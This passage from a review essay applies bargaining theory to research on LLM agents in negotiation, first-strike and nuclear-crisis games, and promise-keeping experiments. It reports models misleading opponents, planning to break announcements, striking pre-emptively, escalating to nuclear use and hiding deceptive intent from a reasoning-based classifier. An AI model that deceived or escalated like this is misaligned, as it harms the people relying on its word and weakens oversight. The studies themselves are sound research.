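The prospects are much better if B can prove its cost instead of just stating it. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) contrasts cheap talk with disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold evidence but not fake it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that disclosure can lead everyone to reveal what they know, which is called unravelling.

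Suppose that B's cost may be 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25, and that when both sides know it, they share the savings from peace equally. B's share would then be 42.5, 40, 37.5, 35 or 32.5 respectively. If B stayed silent whatever its cost, A would offer the average, 37.5. B can do better than that by proving its cost if it is 5 or 10. A would then take silence to mean a cost of 15 or more and offer 35, so B would also prove a cost of 15. That would leave only 20 and 25, for which the average share is 33.75, so B would prove a cost of 20 as well. B therefore stays silent only if its cost is 25, which A can infer from the silence.

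This process can stop if A does not know that B has evidence, because B's silence may then be innocent. It can also stop if the evidence costs too much to provide. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a theory paper about company managers, shows that disclosure costs prevent full disclosure only if some managers would end up worse off after paying the cost than if they had revealed the worst possible news for free. In the example, a B with a cost of 20 gains only 2.5 by showing that its cost is not 25, so it would not pay 3 for the proof. B may also withhold evidence that would lose its value once A saw it, as Japan's war plans would have in 1904.

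B must also expect to share in the savings. If B proves that its cost of fighting is 5 and A then makes a final demand, A will leave B only 35, which is what B could get by fighting. B then has no reason to prove anything, unless A can bind itself not to exploit what it learns. AI agents might find it easier to prove their costs and to bind themselves if they could inspect each other's code.

### Varying what LLM agents know

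*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether hidden information stops LLM agents from settling by revealing it in some negotiations and hiding it in others. A buyer and a seller haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap, and each had a limit, the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Either both agents were told both limits, only one was, or each was told only its own limit and the range in which the other's fell. Five models each played against themselves, in 80 negotiations per condition.

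Hidden information had almost no effect on the number of deals. The agents agreed in 97.5 to 100 per cent of negotiations under every condition. It did not consistently delay deals either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about half a round longer when information was hidden, GPT-5.5 took no longer, and a small Qwen model was slightly faster. Hidden information did change how the two sides split the gain. The table shows the buyer's average percentage of the available gain, counting failed negotiations as zero.

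| Model | Both informed | Only seller informed | Only buyer informed | Neither informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9 | 70.1 | 31.8 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4 | 69.4 | 35.1 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3 | 66.1 | 36.9 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 59.2 | 33.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1 | 58.3 | 34.5 | 40.4 |

The uninformed side did better in every case, although standard theory predicts the opposite. It usually opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit, which agents rarely did when they knew that limit. The informed side could have held firm, but it made a less demanding opening offer than it did under full information and conceded more. The resulting deals are lopsided, but the two sides still settle and both gain.

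The informed agents tried to mislead their opponents. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful, even against one's own interest). Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which mostly means they made misleading claims and withheld information. Their uninformed opponents scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, where 4 is complete trust. A second AI judge ranked the experiments in nearly the same order but gave different scores. The deception did not get the informed agents a better price than their opponents got.

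This was an easy test of whether agents can settle. The rice seller's minimum price was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00, so every possible pair could accept $2.10. Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem cannot arise here because the two ranges don't overlap.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a harder bargaining task, in which hidden information did prevent some deals. The seller's cost and the buyer's value could each be anywhere from 20 to 100, but the researchers kept only pairs that could profitably trade. In one condition the agents knew that a deal was possible but not the other side's limit, and in another they knew both limits. They took turns making offers, and the agent who sent the last message could only accept or reject, much as B can only accept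 A's demand or fight.

GPT-5.1 agents allowed up to four messages reached a deal in 70 per cent of negotiations without exact limits and 93.3 per cent with them. For Grok 4.7 agents allowed up to six messages, the rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent. Each percentage is based on only 30 negotiations, so the increases amount to seven more deals for GPT-5.1 and six more for Grok 4.7.

The additional deals came with much less equal terms. Erdogan and colleagues scored agreements from 0, when one side takes everything, to 1 for an equal split. GPT-5.1's average fell from 0.84 to 0.24, which is like moving from a 70–30 split to about 94–6. This makes sense for an agent that knows exactly how much the other side will accept. In the war example, an A that knew B's cost was 25 would always demand 85, whereas an uninformed A might have asked for a safer 65. Secrecy can therefore protect the weaker side,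 though it also puts the settlement at risk.

Exact information was most useful when there was little to gain from a deal. Erdogan and colleagues also paired different models with each other and compared their scores on a measure that counts a failed negotiation as zero. When the possible gain was 15 or less, all six pairings scored better with exact limits. When the gain was more than 35, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 scored worse with exact limits. This difference may arise because a bluff is more likely to overshoot a narrow bargaining range than a wide one.

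In a third setting, revealing every limit caused deals to fail. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price simultaneously and couldn't revise it. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, but 64.1 per cent when they knew every limit. With full information, sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so their prices often failed to meet. Private information can't explain these failures, because the agents knew the whole bargaining range. They still didn't know which price within it the other side would choose.

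### Missed deals and delay when information is always hidden

Other studies hide information in every negotiation, so they cannot show what difference hiding it makes. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the situation in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. Neither agent knew the other's limit, and in a third of the 15,000 negotiations no deal could benefit both. When a deal could benefit both, the five models reached one 86 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model and its role. Even rational bargainers would probably miss some of these deals, but Bergemann and colleagues do not calculate how many.

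*When LLM Agents Negotiate* has such a benchmark for delay. A buyer knows whether demand for a product will be high or low, and the seller thinks both are equally likely. A rational seller who goes first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer will accept. A low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counter-offer in the second round. The seller is taking the same gamble as A in the war example, except that the penalty is a delay. In the main experiment, the LLM agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for rational agents. After the penalty for delay, they kept 66.2 per cent of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 96.4 per cent for rational agents.

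Hidden information is probably not the main reason for this delay. In the benchmark, it slows negotiations only when the seller goes first, raising the average from 1 round to 1.5, but the LLM agents took about 3 rounds whether the seller went first (2.99) or the buyer did (2.97). Sellers who went first also proposed about 60 units, midway between low and high demand, instead of making an offer that would tell the two kinds of buyer apart. Testing a version in which the seller knew the demand would settle the question.

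In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with agents based on two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with Bayesian agents they wrote themselves. Groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns. The Bayesian agents estimated the other players' private values, revised those estimates after every acceptance or refusal, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain. Their proposals were demanding and often refused, but they achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the greatest possible gain, compared with 54 to 69 per cent for people and GPT-4o and 42 to 45 per cent for Gemini.

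All the players lacked the same information, so the differences between them must come from how they used the information they had. The results don't show how many trades failed because values were hidden. A demanding proposal was less risky than A's demand in the war example, since a refusal used up one turn and did not start a war.

### Whether better models would settle more often

A and B already play perfectly in the war example, so making them more intelligent would not make war less likely. The problem comes from their incentives. But real agents also make mistakes, and *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two. An LLM agent negotiates with a simulated opponent, first normally, then with the best possible estimate of the opponent's hidden limit and attitudes, and finally with their true values. Any improvement from the estimate measures how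 much the agent lost through poor inference. Any further improvement from the true values measures how much it lost to uncertainty that reasoning could not have removed. Any remaining gap from the best possible play comes from misusing correct information. A better model can reduce the first and last of these losses, but reducing the uncertainty takes new evidence.

Better models make fewer mistakes. In the supply-chain study, the weakest group of models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. But the strongest models also took more rounds to agree, 3.25 compared with 2.75.

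OpenAI's o3, in the experiments by Bergemann and colleagues, is the best counterexample to the trade-off between risk and return. As a seller it opened at about three times its cost, far above the other models, and took 77 per cent of the gain, yet closed 95.6 per cent of the possible deals. But o3 could keep lowering its price for up to ten rounds without any penalty for delay, so its high opening price carried little risk, whereas A's demand is risky because it is final.

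LLM agents may also settle often because they give too much away. Qian and colleagues found that their LLM agents tended to offer generous trades that others readily accepted, and the informed agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* conceded when they could have held out. Training could change this. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit as both buyer and seller, it reached fewer deals against itself than before. The total gain fell by as much as 14 percentage points when only one side knew both limits, and the trained sellers became less honest. This is weak evidence about the best current systems, because it comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. But it fits the incentive argument, which predicts that agents that put more weight on profit will risk losing a deal for better terms more often.

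## Whether AI agents attack first when restraint is not enforced

The agents in these bargaining studies could fail to agree, but they could not attack each other. Fearon's two gunslingers can shoot each other, and without a sheriff, knowing more about each other would not make them safe. Two studies from 2026 put LLM agents in a similar position, one using a game with only two moves and the other an elaborate simulated nuclear crisis.

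### Attack or do nothing

The payoffs in Chupilkin's game follow the same order as the gunslingers' preferences. An agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Mutual restraint comes next, then mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks comes last. The agents choose simultaneously, and any attack ends the game, so a victim can't retaliate.

In the baseline version, two agents play for ten periods without knowing how many there will be. Each of the other three versions makes one change to the baseline. One adds a third agent, one tells the agents that there are exactly ten periods, and one lets them post public messages. Chupilkin ran each version 20 times with each of four models, for a total of 320 games. All the agents in a game used the same model.

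The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war. The last column gives the percentage of individual agents that attacked, calculated from the number of attackers in each war.

| Version | All games | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65 | 95 | 90 | 75 | 0 | 49 |
| Three agents | 81.3 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 30 | 62 |
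| Known end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Public messages | 42.5 | 90 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 26 |

Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In the baseline version, GPT-5 kept the peace in one of 20 games and Claude Sonnet in all 20.

Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 started in the first period and the other in the second, so the attackers had no bad experience of their opponents to go on. If they attacked out of distrust, they distrusted their opponents from the start.

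Adding a third agent led to more wars, partly because one more agent might attack. But the share of agents that attacked also rose, from 49 to 62 per cent. Chupilkin suggests that each agent felt more vulnerable when it had to trust two others.

Allowing public messages reduced war, but apparently not because of what the messages said. Agents could read each other's messages only after the first period, when 33 of the 34 wars in this version began. First-period wars still fell from 51 to 33, so the prospect of talking, or just the mention of messages in the instructions, must have made some agents more willing to wait. Messages could prevent few wars after that, because almost every game that survived the first period stayed peaceful with or without them. The result therefore provides very little evidence about whether agents keep their promises.

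### When attacking is the rational choice

Every game with a known end led to war, as the theory predicts. In the tenth and last period, the agents have no future to protect, so attacking is better whatever the other agent does. Rational agents will therefore attack by then at the latest, and every subgame perfect equilibrium contains a war. Even Claude Sonnet, the most peaceful model, attacked in all 20 of these games.

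It is less clear when the war should start, because the baseline instructions do not say whether payoffs add up across periods, and the known-end version changed only what agents knew about the game's length. If only the final outcome counts, an agent that expects mutual attack in the tenth period does better by striking in the ninth. Its opponent can work this out too, and the same reasoning leads back to the first period. Gemini worked through this argument step by step and concluded that it should attack immediately.

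Suppose instead that the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 in each period and that payoffs are summed across periods. An agent that attacks in the ninth period while the other holds back earns 4 and ends the game. If it waits, it earns 3, and then 2 from mutual attack in the tenth, for a total of 5. Peace until the last period is now an equilibrium. Attacking at once is also an equilibrium, since an agent that expects an attack does better by attacking too. In the experiment, 60 of the 80 wars with a known end began in the first period and only one in the tenth.

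The same gap in the instructions leaves the baseline version without a definite prediction. If only the final outcome counts, an agent should attack straight away. If payoffs add up and the game is likely to continue, two agents can rationally hold back for as long as each expects the other to. Both readings appear in the agents' explanations. GPT-5 wrote that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", while Claude Sonnet gave the loss of "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" as a reason not to attack. The difference between 95 per cent and zero may therefore come partly from two interpretations of an incomplete rule, and not only from different degrees of trust. Chupilkin left out numbers on purpose, to keep the models from just doing arithmetic on an arbitrary scale, but without them nobody can say which model played the baseline game correctly.

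Clearer payoffs would still not show whether an agent attacked out of fear or greed. It might expect an attack and try to pre-empt it, or it might expect the other agent to do nothing and attack to get the best outcome for itself. In 25 of the 52 baseline wars, one agent attacked while the other held back. If the instructions ranked mutual restraint above a lone attack, greed would no longer be a reason to attack, and any remaining attacks would be much better evidence of distrust.

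### The reasons the agents gave

Chupilkin also sorted the agents' written explanations by recurring phrases. In the baseline version, 50.8 per cent were mainly about cooperating over an unknown number of periods and 27.9 per cent about precaution or pre-emption. With a third agent, the share about cooperation fell to 41.1 per cent and the share about precaution or pre-emption rose to 34.4 per cent. Reasoning backwards from the final period accounted for 27.3 per cent of explanations when the agents knew which period was the last, compared with 1.2 per cent in the baseline.

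The changes fit the theory, but the percentages overstate how peaceful the typical agent's reasoning was. Each agent wrote one explanation per period, so a game that ended in the first period produced two explanations, while a game that stayed peaceful for ten periods produced 20. Claude Sonnet's 20 peaceful games must account for about 60 per cent of the explanations in the baseline version.

The models' explanations may not be their real reasons, either. Chupilkin warns against assuming that they show how a model thinks. The instructions also list the action before the reasoning, so a model may have written its justification after naming its choice.

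The experiment shows that three of these four models will usually attack first when nothing enforces restraint and attacking alone gives a player the best result. It can't show whether they would reject a good settlement, because the game has no prize to divide, no offers, and no change in either side's strength over time.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a much richer simulation, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, the two sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. Before choosing, each model assessed the situation and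 predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened strategic strikes, which are aimed at cities. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, Payne wrote that losing models "escalated or died trying".

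All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more severe one. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only make things worse, and that some of the study's figures count them as the models' own behaviour. The objection matters because accidents occurred on 46 turns.

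### Why nobody conceded

Under the rules of the simulation, a side could hardly ever have gained by conceding. On each turn, the side that takes the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' values. A side wins by taking a five-point lead, or by holding more territory when time runs out. If the opponent launches a major conventional assault, which has a value of 80, a side that returns to the starting line, at 0, faces a gap of 80. If it proposes a ceasefire instead, at −15, the gap is 95 and it loses more territory.

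In the game, fighting wears down both sides' forces, but a victory is worth the same however much the winner has lost, and there is no outcome in which they settle. Payne explains that territory stands for any contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a contest has no bargaining range, because no division is better for both sides than carrying on. The AI models' refusal to give ground is therefore not a failure to settle in the sense of the bargaining model.

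The scoring also rewards using nuclear weapons first. Until one side has used them, a threat to destroy cities gains no more territory than a much milder nuclear threat. A side that wants its most severe threats to gain more therefore has a reason to use nuclear weapons first, which may help explain why nearly every game included a tactical nuclear strike.

The scenarios also encourage the models to fight. One includes a warning that allies will defect if a leader backs down. Another offers mining rights to whichever side controls more territory after 15 turns and rules out any partial victory, which makes the prize indivisible. A third includes the statement that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and in that scenario Gemini deliberately launched an all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. The attack was pre-emptive, but the instructions had strongly encouraged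 striking first.

The scoring rule does not fully explain the models' behavior, though. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back even when it was losing, and it lost all four of those games against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight. Its median peak escalation was 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 (near the top of the scale) with one. A deadline changes the incentives, because a side that is behind on the last turn has no later chance to recover. But GPT-5.2 lost territory by holding back in the open-ended games, which used the same scoring rule, so its restraint must have come from something other than the score. Payne suspects it came from training that rewards models for answers people approve of, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The deadline games also had more frightening scenarios,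 so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

### Signals, threats and credibility

Payne counted an announcement as honest if the action taken was within 50 points of the action announced. GPT-5.2 met this standard 75 per cent of the time, Claude 72 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. Claude matched its announcement for 84 per cent of less serious actions, those valued below 200, but went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of actions valued between 200 and 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while the stakes are low and exploiting it later.

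The scale may have produced part of this pattern. Most of the conventional military options are 10 points apart, so an action could be five steps beyond the announcement and still count as honest. But from 250 to 950, neighbouring options are at least 100 points apart, so a single step beyond the announcement counts as deception.

False announcements also had limited power to deceive, because the opponent saw each announcement only on the next turn, alongside the action that had followed it. A false announcement could damage or improve a model's reputation, but it could not mislead the opponent about the current turn. In Payne's most dramatic example, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then destroyed Gemini with a surprise nuclear attack. The record of that final turn shows an announcement of 725 and an action of 1,000, but GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, and the accident rule raised it to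 1,000.

Threats seem to have worked poorly. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent took a milder action on the next turn in only 27 per cent of cases. After a model used nuclear weapons, the opponent eased off in 4 of 28 cases. But Payne counts a threat as a failure if the opponent carried on at the same level, even if the threat was meant only to stop a further advance and none followed. The 27 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents eased off when nobody had threatened them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the figure mostly describes how others responded to one model that often failed to follow through.

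The most surprising claim for a theory of commitment is that high credibility on both sides sped conflict up. If each side believes the other's threats, one might expect both to be more careful. Payne bases the claim on the games in which a model played itself:

| Game | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear-level action | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against itself | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
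| GPT-5.2 against itself | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against itself | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Only the Claude game fits. The two sides in the GPT-5.2 game were just as credible, but they played to the 40-turn limit without going beyond nuclear signalling. The low-credibility game reached the nuclear level fastest. Each model played only one game, and the three games used different scenarios, so they are not evidence that credibility speeds up or slows down conflict.

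### Warlike models or warlike rules

Earlier research had already raised the concern that language models escalate too readily. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the texts that models learn from. The classics of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie don't test it, and it doesn't explain why models presumably trained on many of the same books behave so differently.

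The rival explanation is that the models do what the game rewards. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. When the AI players set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the instructions told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also described their moves freely, while those in Payne's simulation chose from a menu. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the aims and the menu separately.

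Small changes to a model's instructions can greatly affect how much it escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the 2024 experiment with a small Mistral model. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. However, the score does not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that conceded everything would have scored very well.

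A game's rules don't fully explain how models play it. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game for two models, either side can win by nuclear attack or conquest, among other routes. After the designers made conquest easier, 28 of 36 matches still ended in nuclear victory, four in conquest and one in peace. Conquests took 12.3 turns on average and nuclear victories 18.9. The models may have been neglecting a quicker route, or conquest may only work against a weak opponent.

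On the evidence so far, the rules of the games explain the two most alarming results, which are that war broke out in all of Chupilkin's games with a known end and that no model made concessions in Payne's. The rules do not explain why GPT-5 attacked and Claude Sonnet waited under identical instructions, or why GPT-5.2 accepted defeat in games it could have tried harder to win. The models' own tendencies evidently also affect how they play, but some of those tendencies favour restraint, even when restraint leads to defeat. To show that a model prefers war for its own sake, a study would need a game in which the model attacks even though attacking clearly leaves it worse off.

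## Whether AI agents keep promises that nobody enforces

In the two-stage game, B fights because A would gain by breaking its promise later. If A kept its promises anyway, and B had reason to believe that it would, the commitment problem would disappear without any enforcement. An experiment has to measure whether A keeps its promises separately from whether B trusts it, because B may doubt an honest A or trust a dishonest one. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) draws the same distinction between trust, which means accepting a risk because of a belief about the other player, and trustworthiness, which is how far the other player reciprocates that trust.

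### How reliable a promise has to be

B does not need to be certain of A. In the two-stage game, B gets 3 by fighting at once. If it waits, it gets whatever A promised if A keeps its word, and 1 if A reneges. Write x for the promised amount and q for the probability, in B's view, that A will keep its word. B should wait if

qx + (1 − q) × 1 ≥ 3.

If A promises 5, B should wait as long as it thinks A is at least 50 per cent likely to keep the promise. A larger promise can make up for more doubt, but an honest A gets 3 from war, so it would rather fight than give away more than 7 of the 10. If A promises 7, B should wait only if it thinks the chance that A will keep the promise is at least one-third. If B trusts A less than that, no promise that an honest A would want to keep can prevent the war.

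B's doubts also leave an honest A with less. If B trusted A completely, A could promise 3 and keep 7, but if B thinks A is equally likely to honor or break its promise, A has to promise 5.

### Which promises models break

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, measured how nine models treat a promise when breaking it carries no penalty. The models played six one-round games in groups of three to five. Each model's instructions included its own public announcement and those of the other players, and the model then chose its real action in private.

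The researchers wrote the announcements themselves to cover every combination that mattered. For each one, a program calculated what the model would earn by keeping its word and what it would earn from every other action, assuming the others kept theirs. In the Public Goods game, for example, each player has 5 tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. If three players announce 5 and keep their word, each ends up with 7.5. If one of them contributes nothing, that player ends up with 10 and the other two with 5 each.

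Models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of all scenarios. The table groups these breaches by who gains and shows how often models committed each type when the game allowed it.

| Type of broken promise | Effect on the model | Effect on the group | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Better | 27.7% |
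| Sabotaging | Does not gain | No better | 19.3% |

The overall rate of broken promises makes the models look more treacherous than they were, because it includes promises whose breaking hurt nobody. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, for example, everyone loses $5 unless someone gives up $1. If two players have said they will volunteer, one can back out and save $1 at nobody's expense, so a negotiating partner has little reason to fear this kind of broken promise.

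Only selfish deviations create a commitment problem, and their rate varies widely between models. In the Public Goods game and the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish, every profitable deviation hurts the group. In these two games, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and the larger of two Qwen models broke their promises almost every time they could profit by doing so.

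The smaller Qwen model never broke a promise selfishly in the Public Goods game, but it may have been repeating the action that the instructions mentioned rather than being honest. In a game where the reward depends on the group's lowest effort, it also stuck to its announcement in about 80 per cent of the scenarios where changing its action would have helped it and harmed nobody.

The models had instructions to maximise their own payout, and players in a one-round game have no reputation to protect, so a rational player would also break every promise it could profit from breaking. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break promises written for them would probably break their own too. This is plausible, but a model might make different promises if it could choose them.

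An AI judge also read the models' explanations for 20,428 broken promises and found that most did not acknowledge breaking a promise. The researchers think this looks more like unreflective profit-seeking than deliberate deception. However, the instructions asked for only brief reasoning, so a model's failure to mention its promise is weak evidence that it overlooked the promise.

### Plans, announcements and actions

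A later experiment let the agents make their own promises. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a group of five agents play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn and privately chose their actions. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5.

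The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model, in per cent.

| Game | Situation | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Sharing the bill rewards expensive orders | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol Bar | A bar is pleasant only if fewer than half go | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | A lake collapses if the group catches too many fish | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
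| Volunteer's Dilemma | Someone must bear a cost or everyone suffers | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Public Goods | Each player gains by contributing less | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Weakest Link | The reward depends on the lowest effort | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke most of them in another. Llama's rate ranged from 10.1 to 98.6 per cent. A model's record in one game is therefore poor evidence of what it will do in another. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), where language models played a more complex board game of alliances and conquest, how often they broke promises also varied by model and type of promise. They broke promises of support and promises to attack most often.

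About 79 per cent of the broken announcements in these single-model groups were planned, meaning that the agent's private plan already named a different action from the one it announced. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was the clearest exception, with only 4.5 per cent planned, so it usually switched actions after hearing the others. The procedure may have inflated the overall figure. Agents had to state separately what they would do and what they would say, which hints that the two could differ, and they saw their plan again before the final choice. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reveal what drives a model's choice.

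Breaking an announcement can benefit the other side. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 per round, almost the 3 that everyone gets when all order the cheap dish. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2. The Llama agents gave each other an average trust score of only 1.07 out of 5, even though their partners had treated them better than promised.

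Agents can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the Public Goods game, GPT-5.2's agents broke 97 per cent of their announcements in the first round and 5 per cent in the last. But by then they earned 5.03 on average, barely more than the 5 each player earns when nobody contributes. They had learned to admit that they would contribute almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.6's agents broke 100 per cent of their announcements in the first round and 8 per cent in the last, while their earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so they must have begun to promise real contributions and make them. Honesty helps two sides reach a settlement only when they also promise to cooperate.

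### When agents disagree about what an announcement means

Shi and colleagues also mixed models within a group. When one Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT-5.2 agents and announced first, it earned 0.82 per round and they earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. The researchers attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments while the other two models treated them as cheap talk. When the others announced the cheap dish, Llama ordered it too, but they ordered the expensive one and Llama had to share the bill. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing more announcements, which it apparently believed.

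However, when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more per round than the GPT-5.2 agents. A fixed difference in how the models understand announcements therefore cannot explain both outcomes.

Groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 had a different problem. In the first round, about 90 per cent of these agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, all of them announced and ordered the expensive dish, and their trust scores had risen from about 1.3 to 4. They still earned 2 each, when they could all have earned 3. Each agent could now predict the others, but none was willing to make and keep a promise that it could gain by breaking, which is what solving a commitment problem requires.

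### Whether the content of a message matters

Messages might affect how agents play even if nobody treats them as promises. Lorè and colleagues tested this with four small open models in repeated two-player games. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages, and 18.9 per cent of the time when each player sent one sentence before each round. Messages also raised the rate of cooperation from 58.6 to 82.1 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

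To find out why, the researchers went back to decisions from recorded games, replaced only the latest message and recalculated how likely the model was to choose each action. In some versions they swapped the labels, so an agent saw its own message as its partner's or its partner's message as its own. In others they used irrelevant text, beginning "The sky is blue. Grass is green." The table shows how three of the replacements changed the expected rate of switching, in percentage points, compared with no message. Negative numbers mean less switching.

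| Text shown | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | −12.9 | −4.4 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Irrelevant text | −7.4 | −4.8 | +0.6 | −2.4 |
| Irrelevant text, labelled as the partner's message | +8.2 | +0.5 | +6.4 | +10.9 |

The content of the message mattered, since all four models played more steadily with the real message than with the irrelevant one when both carried the partner's label. But the presence of text also had an effect. For Falcon, remarks about the sky worked as well as the partner's real message. The real message clearly did better than both no message and plain irrelevant text only for Qwen.

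It is unclear how much of this is strategic. Without messages, 91.5 per cent of Qwen agents changed their action after every round, including in a game where one action is always better. The messages may mostly have interrupted an odd habit of small models. The researchers also did not measure whether agents did what they had said they would do, and an agent can play steadily without keeping its promises.

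*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) measured how often agents broke promises to cooperate in a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma, using one small model, Gemma 3 12B. Agents with no instructions about honesty broke only 1.1 per cent of their promises, while agents instructed to deceive broke 84 per cent. The 1.1 per cent rate contrasts sharply with GPT-5's behaviour in the one-round games, but here a partner could retaliate in the next round.

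In this experiment, a random error reversed one action in ten, so a player could not tell an accident from a betrayal from the action alone. Honest agents used messages to explain themselves. Their chance of returning to cooperation after both had defected rose from 9 to 22 per cent.

Messages also helped deceivers when the others could not exclude them. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, a single deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a classifier trained on the deceivers' written reasoning did no better than chance at telling which promises the agent meant to keep. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity separated sincere from insincere promises perfectly, though only 25 of the promises were sincere. A negotiating partner normally could not use either classifier, because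 it would see only the messages.

### Promises that an agent cannot carry out

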